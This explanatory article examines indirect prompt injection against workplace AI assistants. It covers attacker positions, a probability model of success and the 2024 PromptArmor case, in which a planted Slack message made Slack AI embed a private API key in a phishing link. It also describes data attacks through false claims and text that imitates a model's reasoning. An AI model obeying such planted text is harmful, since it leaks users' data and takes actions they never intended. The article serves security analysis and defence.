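# Attacks on workplace AI assistants by people outside the workspace

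## How can text written by a stranger control a workplace AI assistant?

A workplace AI assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, answers questions and carries out tasks inside the software an organisation uses for chat, email, documents and support tickets. It is built around a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces more text. The assistant is useful because it can read the organisation's own material. Colleagues write most of this material, but customers, suppliers, job applicants and strangers write some of it too, since anyone who knows an employee's email address can send them a message.

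A workspace is an organisation's private area in such software, with its accounts, channels, files and mailboxes. A member is a person with a full account there, and an outsider is an attacker with no account there of any kind. Before AI assistants were introduced, an outsider generally had to steal a password, deceive an employee or find a flaw in the code to get something done inside the workspace. Now an outsider can also write text that the assistant later reads and acts on while working for an employee.

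### What happens to an ordinary question

Suppose an employee asks, "What is the status of project X?" The model learned nothing about project X in training, so the assistant has to look for the answer. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the mail, chats and documents available to that employee, adds what it finds to the question, sends the combined text to the model, and returns the model's answer to the employee.

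Microsoft calls the search-and-add step grounding; the general term is retrieval. The model's context is all the text it is given to produce an answer. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes a typical layout as standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant, then the employee's question, then excerpts from the documents the search found. For project X, those excerpts might be a chat message from the project lead, a paragraph of a planning document and last Tuesday's email from a supplier.

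Assistants can also use connectors, which are links that let them read from or write to services beyond the mailbox and the file store, such as a customer database or a calendar. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, which Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes as an open standard, led by the AI company Anthropic, for connecting models to outside data and tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the model can request. The model produces a structured request with the function's name and inputs, the surrounding software runs the function, and the result goes back into the context, where it can affect the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026,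 with a growing share that take actions. So the same assistant that reports on project X may also be able to write to the supplier about a missed date.

Copilot fetches only what the signed-in employee has permission to open, so an intern's question does not bring up the board's papers. This protects confidential documents, but the permission check does not depend on who wrote a text. The supplier's email passes the check because it is in the employee's mailbox, and a stranger's email passes for the same reason.

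### Why the model cannot dependably tell content from commands

The model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. Nothing in that sequence enforces a separation between the employee's question and the stranger's email.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem to an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes them. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever prevent prompt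 injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection. Microsoft likewise advises designers to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to contain the damage.

Developers mark which text in the context comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and train the model to give each its proper weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how well these labels work. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on passages that were identical except for their labels, so the probes could learn only the trace that a label leaves. They then applied the probes to a conversation that included the model's own reasoning, and found that the results depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on its label. On average, the probe gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels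 were correct, 83% when they were removed, and 85% when they wrongly marked everything as the user's words.

The same confusion predicted successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest level of confusion measured by the probes to 70% at the highest. In another of the team's tests, plain planted commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where 26% succeeded. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. Training had taught the models to refuse familiar attacks without necessarily teaching them to recognize where a text came from.

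Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because whether a sentence is a command depends on the task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That line is content to report if the employee asked for a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the employee asked the assistant to do what the document requests.

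An attacker can sometimes use a false claim instead of a command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether that claim is true. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails and tested two of Meta's injection detectors on them. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which asserted some authority in only one version. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They saw only the email and not what the employee had asked for, so the result is stronger evidence against judging emails in isolation than against detection in general. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found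 the same weakness in working products, where false data containing no instructions led web-browsing and coding agents to take actions their users had not intended.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop all such attacks. Any false claim an attacker makes could be true in another case, so a rule strict enough to reject it will also reject honest messages. This argument depends on the assistant being unable to check the claim. If the assistant can look up a claimed approval in the finance system, a false claim is much less likely to work.

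### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is the name for attacks that exploit this mixing of instructions and data. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. The US standards body NIST (2025) separates two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the hostile text into it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who places instructions in content that the system later reads while working for someone else. Indirect injection often harms the user, who has done nothing unusual.

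Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that whoever attacked a model was also the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could work remotely by placing text where the model was likely to retrieve it, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program. Some of their delivery routes were passive, such as a web page that a search might retrieve, and others were active, such as an email sent to someone whose mail program has a built-in model.

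The attack described in David C's article takes even less effort. A recruiter's system uses a model to score applicants' CVs, and one applicant hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the system because the system is built to read CVs.

Retrieval can also expose many users to one planted text. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes an attacker who submits a document through a legitimate channel, such as a support ticket, that feeds an organisation's searchable document store. The text can then affect every user whose question retrieves it. A filter that checks only what users type will miss it, because their questions are innocent.

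### Describing the attacker

In security, a threat model is a description of the assumed attacker's goals, initial access, knowledge and abilities. Calling an assistant "secure" means little without one, because a defence that stops a stranger may do nothing against a colleague.

NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, corrupting its output, obtaining private information and getting around restrictions on use. Attackers' knowledge ranges from full access to the model's inner workings to almost nothing. Of the means NIST lists, the two that matter most for workplace assistants are query access, the ability to ask the model questions, and resource control, the ability to change material the model will read. Direct injection uses query access, while indirect injection needs only resource control, which an outsider can gain by sending an email.

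A threat model for the project X assistant might describe an attacker who wants the project's unpublished budget. The attacker has no account, but knows which assistant the organisation uses, can guess the project's name, and can send email to one employee. Of these details, starting access varies most, from full membership to a guest account to no account.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a supplier can steer an AI assistant while controlling only the text attached to its own product. The supplier cannot see the user's private information, change the assistant's instructions or tools, or alter the public facts about the product. With GPT-5 as the assistant, text written to steer it raised the share of cases in which users approved the supplier's product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments, compared with neutral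 text. Language models simulated the users, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real buyers would give way. The assistant did help the supplier, though, by matching the product to private preferences that the supplier never saw. Wang and colleagues state that permission to publish content does not include authority to direct someone else's agent.

### Acting with an employee's permissions

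Under ordinary access control, a person logs in and the system checks each request against what that person is allowed to do. Someone who cannot log in cannot make requests. Surapani and colleagues write that conventional software ties authorisation to an authenticated user, whereas in an assistant several steps of planning and retrieval may separate the user's request from the action.

If a stranger's email leads the assistant to open the project budget, the request comes from the employee's session with the employee's rights. It passes every check because the employee is allowed to open the budget, and the system has no record that someone outside prompted the request. According to Microsoft (2025), the possible harm ranges from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials.

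A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there. Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. It had authority from both the user and the system's owners, and no way to express which one it was using at a given moment.

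Hardy's remedy was to bind each permission to a specific file and purpose. David C doubts that language models can be fixed so cleanly and calls them "inherently confusable". The article repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If this rule were applied strictly, an assistant would lose its sensitive tools whenever it opened mail from outside.

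Some writers use "confused deputy" more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it for an agent with greater rights than its user, such as one that gives salary figures to an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary database. This can happen under an agent identity, where the assistant has its own permissions, which an administrator sets and all its users share. The usual solution is delegated access, where the assistant works with the permissions of whoever asked, as Copilot does when it searches. Delegated access stops employees from getting data they aren't allowed to see, but it doesn't stop a stranger whose text controls the assistant, because the assistant can still use the permissions of the employee it is working for.

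### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can steal private data through an assistant that has access to that data, can receive text or images the attacker controls, and has a way to send data out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

A workplace assistant meets the first condition by design, because organisations buy it to read private material. It meets the second as soon as it reads a mailbox that accepts outside mail. The third is a way for data to leave, which could be a message, a link the employee clicks, or an image the software loads from a web server. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, including Slack, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and notes that vendors usually fixed it by blocking the way out. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak',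 the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) applies the same test to Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a single email from outside supplied the untrusted text.

Connectors make it easy to meet the conditions by accident. Someone may add a tool that reads private files one month and a tool that fetches web pages the next. Each is harmless alone, and no vendor can see the combination. Sometimes one connector is enough, as in Willison's example of one for the code-hosting service GitHub that could read anyone's public comments, access private code and publish changes.

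The test covers only data theft. An outsider who wants the assistant to approve a refund, or to report that project X is on schedule when it is not, does not need to extract any data.

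## What positions can an attacker hold, and what does each allow?

An attacker's position is what they can write, read and command before the attack begins. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes outsiders who can only place content where a system will find it, legitimate users with limited access, and people who can tamper with the models or tools that go into the system. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) further divides outsiders into those who type to an assistant directly, as any visitor to a shop's chatbot can, and those who control only a web page or document that the assistant may read and who may never have used the assistant.

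A workplace assistant needs a finer division, because organisations give people different levels of access. A guest has a limited account, which usually covers only certain channels or projects. A partner user belongs to another organisation and takes part in a channel that the two organisations share. Outsiders differ in how their text gets in. Some can send it, some depend on an employee to bring it in, and some have to get an employee to click a link. This makes six positions, leaving aside people who tamper with the software itself.

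| Position | What they can write | Can they question the assistant or see its answers? | What help they need | How easily the organisation can identify them | Does removing an account stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Messages, files and pages in most of the workspace | Yes, both | None to ask questions; to reach a colleague's data, the colleague must ask something that retrieves the planted text | Easily: a named account | It ends their questions, but planted text stays until someone deletes it |
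| Guest | Messages and files in the channels open to them | Depends on the product and its settings | An invitation, then a question that retrieves the text | Easily: a marked account with a known sponsor | It ends new messages, but old ones stay |
| Partner user | Messages and files in the shared channel | Often neither, though they can read any answer posted in that channel | A connection between the organisations, then a question that retrieves the text | Fairly easily: the employer is known, but another organisation runs the account | Disconnecting the partner ends new messages, but old ones may stay |
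| Outsider who sends content in | Emails, calendar invitations, support tickets, form entries | No | Often only an ordinary question to the assistant | With difficulty: addresses are cheap and can be false | There is no account, and blocking one address leaves others |
| Outsider whose file or page an employee brings in | A document, web page or code repository | No | An employee must upload the file or send the assistant to the page | With difficulty: the employee appears as the source | There is no account; someone must find and remove the content |
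| Outsider who gets an employee to click a link | A request to the assistant, carried inside the link | No | One click by a signed-in employee | With difficulty: the request looks like the employee's own | There is no account; the vendor must close the route |

### Writing to an assistant and questioning it

Members can ask the assistant questions and read its answers, so a member whose planted message has no effect can see that, reword it and try again the same afternoon. An outsider can't see whether a message worked, because the assistant's answer goes to the employee who asked. An outsider who wants data therefore also needs an exit route, meaning a way for data in the assistant's context to reach them.

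Guests and partner users fall in between, and products differ in the AI access they give them. In the chat service Slack, a person's AI features depend partly on whether they are a member or a guest. Microsoft has extended Copilot in Teams, its chat and meeting software, to some users from linked organisations, but not to other external users, who can still post messages. Claude Tag is an Anthropic assistant that people summon by name in Slack channels. According to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, it is off by default in any channel with a guest and never works in channels shared with another company. If an administrator enables it in a channel with guests, the guests can give it tasks and read its replies. By default, anyone in the connected workspace can use it, even without a Claude account.

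When an assistant answers anyone in a channel, permission to post there is close to permission to command the assistant. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, working email, chat and file access, then planted instructions in each. Group-chat messages from an unverified participant succeeded with all five models they tried, while most of the instructions in emails, documents and web posts failed. One likely reason is that the software around a model may pass it chat messages in a role meant for instructions, but emails as tool results.

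### Help, identification and removal

Outsiders who send content into the workspace need the least help, since an ordinary question may retrieve text already in the mailbox. Researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim does not have to click anything, but they disagree about whether asking the assistant a question counts as taking part. The Hacker News withheld the label from a 2026 attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, because the victim had to upload the attacker's file and then make a normal request. Another attack on Rovo put the instructions in a link and needed only one click from a signed-in employee. Such a link puts the attacker's words where the employee's question would go, so the assistant does not have to retrieve anything.

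Members can identify a guest within seconds. Slack shows a square or triangle beside a guest's name, and its directory lists who invited the guest, which channels the guest can enter and when the account will expire. According to the University of Michigan's *Slack* help page, a banner in a shared channel shows how many external people are present and names their organisation. This visibility deters people, because a member who plants hostile text risks their job and a guest risks a contract. Someone who writes from a throwaway email address risks very little, and if an employee uploads a stranger's file, the workspace records the employee as its source.

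Removing an attacker's account prevents new messages but leaves the old ones in place. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* points out that an attacker may place text in a document store long before anyone asks the question that retrieves it. The attacker's account may be closed by then.

In Slack channels that two companies share, only the organisation that sent a message can edit or delete it, so the host cannot remove a hostile partner user's messages. If the host disconnects the partner entirely, files from the other side become inaccessible, but the channel stays usable for its owner and Slack archives direct messages with their history intact. If the host removes the partner from only one channel, people in the two organisations can still send each other direct messages as long as they share at least one other channel.

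Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of facts about the user that they consult in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) models an attacker who controls only a document, email or web page, cannot read or write the memory directly, and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker plants text there to try to make the assistant save a false statement as if it were a genuine memory. If an administrator later deletes the document, the saved statement remains in the assistant's memory.

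### The chance that an attack succeeds

To steal data through planted text, an attacker has to get through four steps. First, the text must arrive where the assistant can search, which happens with probability d. Then, for each question the employee asks, the assistant retrieves the text with probability r, the model follows it with probability f if it was retrieved, and the data reaches the attacker with probability x if the model followed it.

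Once the text has arrived, a single question leads to theft with chance r·f·x, and does not with chance 1 − r·f·x. If the employee asks n questions and each is a fresh trial, all of them pass harmlessly with chance (1 − r·f·x)^n. The chance of at least one theft from this employee is therefore

d × (1 − (1 − r·f·x)^n)

With the invented figures d = 0.9, r = 0.02, f = 0.05, x = 0.5 and n = 100, each question carries a risk of 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Over 100 questions the risk is about 4.9%, which falls to about 4.4% when multiplied by d, the chance of delivery.

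An outsider can send the same email to 200 people with little more effort than sending it to one. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, note that the reach of indirect injection does not depend on the attacker's effort. At a 4.4% risk per recipient, the attacker would expect to succeed against about nine of the 200, and at least one success is almost certain. If a better model followed the injected text only one-twentieth as often (f = 0.0025), the risk per recipient would fall to about 0.2%, but the chance of at least one success among the 200 would still be about 36%.

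A member who multiplies attempts in this way leaves their name on every copy. The terms also change for the other positions. When an employee uploads a file and asks about it, r is close to 1 because the assistant has to read the file to answer, but d is now the chance that someone uploads it. With a hostile link, d is the chance that someone clicks it, and the only question is the one in the link.

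#### What determines each step

Many experiments skip the retrieval step. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that earlier tests often put the hostile text in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email, or searched a collection with only one hostile item in it. Such a test in effect sets r to 1. Chang and colleagues instead planted text in 11 public research collections, covering subjects such as news, finance and science, and searched them with natural questions. Ordinary hostile text was never retrieved, but text tuned to a particular question was retrieved nearly every time, even though the researchers could not see the other documents in the collection.

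The value of r can range from tiny to near 1, depending on how well the attacker can guess what employees will ask. An outsider who knows only a company's name has to guess at common subjects such as travel expenses, while a partner user on project X has a good idea of what people will ask about it. In the invented example, the assistant reads the text twice on average over 100 questions at r = 0.02. If an attacker guesses a question that the employee asks only twice, and the assistant retrieves the text both times, the result is again about 4.4%.

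The chance f depends on the model and the wording of the text, and it is the number a security team can be least sure of. Some designers prefer not to rely on it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) assumes that once planted text takes hold, the attacker controls every later choice the agent makes about its tools. A cautious reviewer can go further and set f to 1, which raises the risk per recipient from 4.4% to 57% if the other invented figures stay the same. The reviewer then has to rely on the remaining terms for safety, above all x, because an attacker with no exit route gets no data even if the model always follows the planted text.

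*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using ratings instead of percentages. In its example, a malicious customer writes to the support address of a small booking business, where an OpenClaw assistant reads the mail. To steal other customers' records, the attacker must both redirect the assistant and get the records out. The analysts rate the easiest route for each task, and the lower rating becomes the likelihood of the whole attack. Cutting the assistant's program environment off from the network left the overall risk at "very high", because data could still leave by email or through an image's web address in a chat reply. A route out that needed a click got a lower rating than one that did not, but this did not reduce the overall risk while easier routes remained open. The risk fell to "moderate" only when the analysts also limited who could receive email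 and removed suspicious web addresses from replies. Even then, they rated the customer as highly likely to redirect the assistant, because its job is to read customers' mail.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are expert judgements. Taking the lower rating can also understate the danger when several middling routes exist side by side. Few organisations could measure the percentage formula's r or f for their own staff, and a result of "4.4%" can look more exact than the guesses behind it. The formula is more useful for comparing changes, such as halving x or doubling the number of recipients, than for predicting how many thefts will occur.

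#### Why the trials are not independent

The formula treats every question and every recipient as an independent trial. In practice, the 200 recipients probably use the same mail filter, assistant and model.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a mail filter blocks hostile emails nine times out of ten, so d = 0.1, and that f is back at 0.05. If the filter handled each of the 200 copies independently, about 20 would arrive, and the chance of at least one theft would be 62%. If it treats identical emails the same way, it will either block all 200 or let them all through. The chance of at least one theft then falls to about 10%, but when the filter does fail, the attacker can expect around ten thefts. Attackers can vary the wording to make the filter's decisions more independent again.

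The figure for f is just as ambiguous. If f = 0.05 means that the model follows any given text on one attempt in twenty, the attack will almost certainly succeed on at least one of the 200 recipients in the first example. It could also mean that the model always follows one text in twenty and never follows the others. An attacker who sends the same text to all 200 recipients would then have about a 5% chance of success. Real models probably fall between these extremes, and it is not always clear which of the two a published success rate measures.

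A vendor's repair also affects every copy at once. According to The Hacker News, Atlassian closed the link route into Rovo on July 8, 2026, by changing its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. If an attack depends on one flaw, a repair like this can cut its chance of success from high to zero for every customer, and only the questions that employees asked before the repair count towards n.

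### Does the assistant expose anything new?

Vendors often answer worries about these assistants by pointing to permissions. Slack says its AI searches never return a result that its ordinary search would not, and Microsoft gives a similar assurance about Copilot. If employees can see only what they could already open, a stranger's email may seem unable to expose anything.

Data can be stolen even if the vendors' statements are entirely true, because permissions only control who may open a document. An organisation that lets a project manager read an unpublished budget relies on the manager's judgement not to pass it on, but planted text can cause the assistant to send it without the manager deciding to. According to The Hacker News's report on Rovo, the attacks did not break the permission system, but they created a way for permitted data to leave without the permission holder choosing to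 send it.

The objection is correct that the damage is limited, since under delegated access an attacker who succeeds against one employee gets at most what that employee can reach. An attacker gains much more from a finance director's assistant than from an intern's, so counting successful attacks is a poor way to measure loss.

Yet people can often open far more files than they know about. *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article in the IT trade publication Petri, describes organisations whose files have been open to too many people for years. Hardly anyone noticed, because nobody knew where to look. Copilot makes such files easy to find, whether for a curious member or an outsider using planted text. The article blames neglected permissions and advises organisations to restrict what Copilot can find in the most sensitive areas before looking for overshared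 files elsewhere. This would reduce what an attacker can take from each employee, but it would not protect the project budget from theft through the manager's own assistant, because the manager needs to read the budget.

Viewing rights also have no bearing on false answers or unwanted actions.

### When a member is the more dangerous attacker

Some assistants work with their own access rights rather than those of the person asking, contrary to what the permissions argument assumes. In Slack channels, Claude Tag works under an agent identity, with service accounts set up by an administrator. Everyone in a channel can do the same things with it, and Anthropic notes that the same request can do more in an engineering channel than in a general one. In a direct message, it uses the person's own accounts and connectors.

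Anthropic presents the channel arrangement as predictable and easy to audit, because the assistant's actions appear under accounts that the security team already knows. But it may also let a member with few rights of their own get data or actions through the channel that their own accounts would refuse. This attacker can ask the assistant directly, without hiding any text or waiting for a colleague to ask the right question. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists this low-privilege insider separately from the attacker who plants content, and the defences differ. Careful control over who joins a channel and what the assistant can reach from it helps against the insider, but filtering incoming email does not.

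Members can also leave standing instructions. In a Claude Tag channel, any member can write to the assistant's memory and create scheduled jobs, and can set the channel's instructions unless an administrator has blocked this. Scheduled jobs run with the channel's credentials, so they can reach only what the channel can, but they can keep running when nobody is asking questions. Removing the assistant from a channel does not erase its memory or jobs there, and adding it back restores them.

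An attacker with an account can also question the assistant repeatedly. Balashov and colleagues simulated an insider who extracts a secret through a series of harmless-looking questions, each based on the answers so far. In one case, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. In another, yes-or-no questions recovered a secret key at about one bit per question, so a 128-bit key would take around 128 questions. These results assume that the assistant can retrieve material the questioner has no right to see, which properly enforced delegated access would keep out of the context. The simulation therefore applies better to assistants with their own permissions, or to workspaces with faulty permissions, than to assistants strictly limited to what the person asking may see.

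When delegated access works properly, a member gains less by questioning the assistant, because it can only help them search faster through documents they could already open. To get at a colleague's private files, they have to plant text and wait, as an outsider does. Each attempt is still more likely to succeed than an outsider's, because they know project names and have often seen how colleagues phrase their questions. If the assistant posts an answer in a channel they belong to, they can also read it there and don't need another way to get the data out.

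## Did the attacker in the 2024 Slack AI case need an account?

The attacker needed an account in the version of the attack that researchers tested. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that a member of a Slack workspace could plant a message and use it to steal a secret from a colleague's private channel. Slack released a fix six days after receiving the report and described the attacker as someone with an account. PromptArmor argued that a product change that week had opened the attack to outsiders, but it had not tested an attack by an outsider.

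### What Slack AI could read

Slack AI was then a paid add-on that answered questions about a workspace's messages. Like Copilot, it searched with the permissions of the employee who asked, and Slack had designed it to show the answer only to that employee. It drew on the company's own material, not the public internet.

Only the people in a private Slack channel can read it, but any workspace member can search and read a public channel without joining. Slack AI could therefore base an answer on a public channel that the employee had never opened.

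### The two demonstrations

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* starts with a developer who keeps an API key, a secret string that lets software use an online service, in a private channel with nobody else in it. The attacker is a member of the workspace who cannot open that channel. They create a public channel, stay its only member, and post one message there. The message is worded like an answer to a question about the key and contains an instruction for the model.

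Later the developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds the developer's note and the attacker's message, and both go into the model's context. Slack AI follows the attacker's instruction and, instead of the key, displays a false error message with a link for logging in again. The link leads to the attacker's website, and the model has included the key in the URL. When the developer clicks the link, the attacker's server records the key.

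The permission system worked correctly, since the developer was entitled to read both messages. The model failed to separate content from commands. The attacker never saw the private channel and did not need to, because the model copied the key into the link.

PromptArmor says an attacker does not need to know what confidential data a colleague has stored, though the planted message in its demonstration named the service that the key belonged to. PromptArmor suspected that the name was unnecessary. It inferred this from the search results, because the developer's question also brought up other messages about API keys. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, treated the key as an example and was more concerned that attackers had many chances to plant text in a workspace.

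The second demonstration used phishing rather than stealing data directly. The attacker again posted in a public channel of their own, this time with text aimed at anyone who asked Slack AI for messages from a particular person, such as their manager. Slack AI responded with a link to a site that tricks people into giving up passwords or other data. An attacker could target a specific victim by changing the name in the planted text, for instance by naming an executive's closest subordinate to reach the executive.

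Both attacks required the employee to ask a suitable question and then click the link, so neither was zero-click. A cautious employee might have noticed the unfamiliar web address.

### Why the source was hard to trace

Slack AI cites the messages behind its answers so that employees can check them. In the first demonstration, the citation pointed only to the developer's private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. A developer who wondered about the error would therefore have found little besides their own note. In the second demonstration, the citation led to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random, but two examples are too few to tell how often they fail.

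SC Media, a security news site, pointed out that posting hostile text in a public channel raises the chance of discovery. But large workspaces have so many channels that one with a single member can easily go unnoticed, and PromptArmor noted that colleagues would see it only if they searched for it. Anyone who found the channel would see the attacker's account name on the message.

### Slack's first answer and the patch

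PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on August 14. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent more videos and said it intended to publish. After another exchange on August 16, Slack replied on August 19 that the evidence was insufficient. Slack wrote that the information in the first video had been posted in a public channel, as the citation showed, and that all members can search public channels, which it called "intended behavior."

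PromptArmor had reported that a message in a public channel could determine what Slack AI did with a message in a private one. Slack's reply was right about how its search worked, but it did not address that finding. Slack also relied on a citation to establish where the information came from, though the API key demonstration showed that a citation could omit the message that had shaped the answer. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. PromptArmor was kinder, saying that Slack's security team had responded quickly and made a real effort to understand an unfamiliar kind of attack.

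PromptArmor published its findings on August 20. Slack (2024) announced on August 21 that it had deployed a patch the day before, although SC Media dated the patch to August 21. According to Slack, an attacker who had an "existing account" in the victim's workspace could, in a narrow set of cases, have used phishing to get some data from other users. Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

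In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, Slack described the attacker slightly differently, as someone with "access to a Slack workspace" who tricked another user in the same workspace. This wording is looser, because people can have access without full membership, but it still places the attacker inside the workspace. Slack did not explain in either statement what the patch changed.

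### The file change of August 14

On the day PromptArmor sent its report, Slack AI also began using files. According to Slack's help page from the time, search answers would draw on most types of uploaded file, with exceptions such as images and spreadsheets. The change applied by default, but administrators could restrict it.

PromptArmor argued that attackers "may not even have to be in Slack" any more. An outsider could hide instructions in a PDF, for example in white text on a white page, and wait for an employee to download the file and upload it to the workspace. PromptArmor had finished its tests before August 14 and said it had not tried this attack, but it considered the attack highly likely to work. It advised administrators to stop Slack AI from reading documents until Slack fixed the problem.

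Some later coverage dropped that caution. Techzine's *Slack AI tricked into helping hackers steal data* reported that the attack was already possible if a user loaded such a PDF into Slack. Willison wrote only that a document could "potentially" contain the text. *SecAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, described only the tested version, with an attacker inside the Slack group. Its October text described the attack as working in the "current" Slack AI, about two months after Slack had announced the patch. SC Media asked Salesforce, Slack's owner, about the attack through files and received no answer.

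PromptArmor had in effect tested part of the outsider version by showing that Slack AI would follow instructions in a retrieved message and put private data into a link. It had not shown that Slack AI would extract hidden text from a PDF, that a search would select the right passage from it, or that the model would follow instructions in a file as readily as those in a message. The last of these is a real uncertainty, since planted documents worked far less often than group-chat messages in Zhao and colleagues' later tests of OpenClaw.

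An outsider also has less control over where the text ends up. The member in PromptArmor's demonstration chose a public channel, so a question from any colleague could retrieve the message. A stranger's PDF goes wherever the employee puts it. It could affect the whole workspace if shared in a public channel, but only the people in the conversation if shared in a direct message.

It is also unclear from the public statements whether Slack's patch blocked attacks through files. A patch that stopped the AI from displaying links that carry private data would have worked against both messages and files, but a patch that only changed how the model treated messages could have left the file route open.

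### Why both descriptions can be accurate

The attack that PromptArmor carried out required an account, and Slack was describing only that attack. PromptArmor was also considering who else might exploit the same weakness now that Slack AI read files, but it was not reporting the result of an experiment. The two statements are therefore compatible.

The attacker needed the account only to post the message. Slack AI then retrieved the text because it matched the question, the model followed it because it read like an instruction, and the developer's click sent the key to the attacker. An attacker who could get text into the same context by another route would not need an account.

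Uploaded files offered a route for attackers without an account. While Slack AI read only messages, a security team could reasonably assume that the text it read came from people who could post in the workspace. From August 14, it also read uploaded files, including documents that employees had received from customers, suppliers and job applicants. Someone with an account still had to upload the attacker's document, but an employee could do so without knowing that it contained an attack.

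More people could write something Slack AI might read on August 15 than on August 13, although the model's weakness and the permission rules had not changed. A team that had approved the product in July because it believed only insiders could attack it would have had an outdated threat model by mid-August, which is why a review needs repeating after such a change. Researchers later demonstrated attacks by complete outsiders on other workplace assistants.

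### What Slack's AI features read now

By late 2026, Slack's assistant, Slackbot, can use everything public in the workspace and everything private that the employee using it can open. It reads PDFs of up to 100 pages, as well as images and CSV files, which Slack AI's search left out in 2024. It can also use the employee's calendar and connected apps, and it reads any web page linked in the employee's request.

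Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* explains how AI answers came to include material from Google Drive and GitHub. Some such sources routinely contain text by people outside the organisation. Administrators and employees must both approve each source. As in 2024, the search returns only what the employee has permission to open in that source.

Outsiders can even post in Slack without an account. By default, any channel member can get an email address for the channel, and Slack states that anyone with the address can send email into it. Slack's *Privacy Principles* lists emails among the uploaded files that feed AI search answers. If Slack handles mail sent to a channel's address in the same way, a stranger who learned the address could get text to the assistant without persuading an employee to upload anything. This is an inference from Slack's documentation,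 not a demonstrated attack.

Administrators can choose whether Slackbot uses all shared files, only uploaded files, or no files. Web search is off by default. In 2025 Slack called the second option "internal files", but the term covered any file created in or uploaded to Slack, rather than linked from a service such as Google Drive. By that definition, a stranger's PDF becomes internal as soon as an employee uploads it. Only the "no files" option blocks the route that PromptArmor described, and it also stops Slackbot from answering employees' questions from their own documents.

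An earlier version of Slack's security page covered permissions, data retention and accuracy but did not mention prompt injection. The current page says that, among other safeguards, Slack has changed how it assembles the model's context to reduce the risk of prompt injection, and that it filters web addresses to prevent phishing. The first safeguard is directly relevant to the planted instruction in the 2024 case, and the second to the link. Slack gives no figures for how often either one works.

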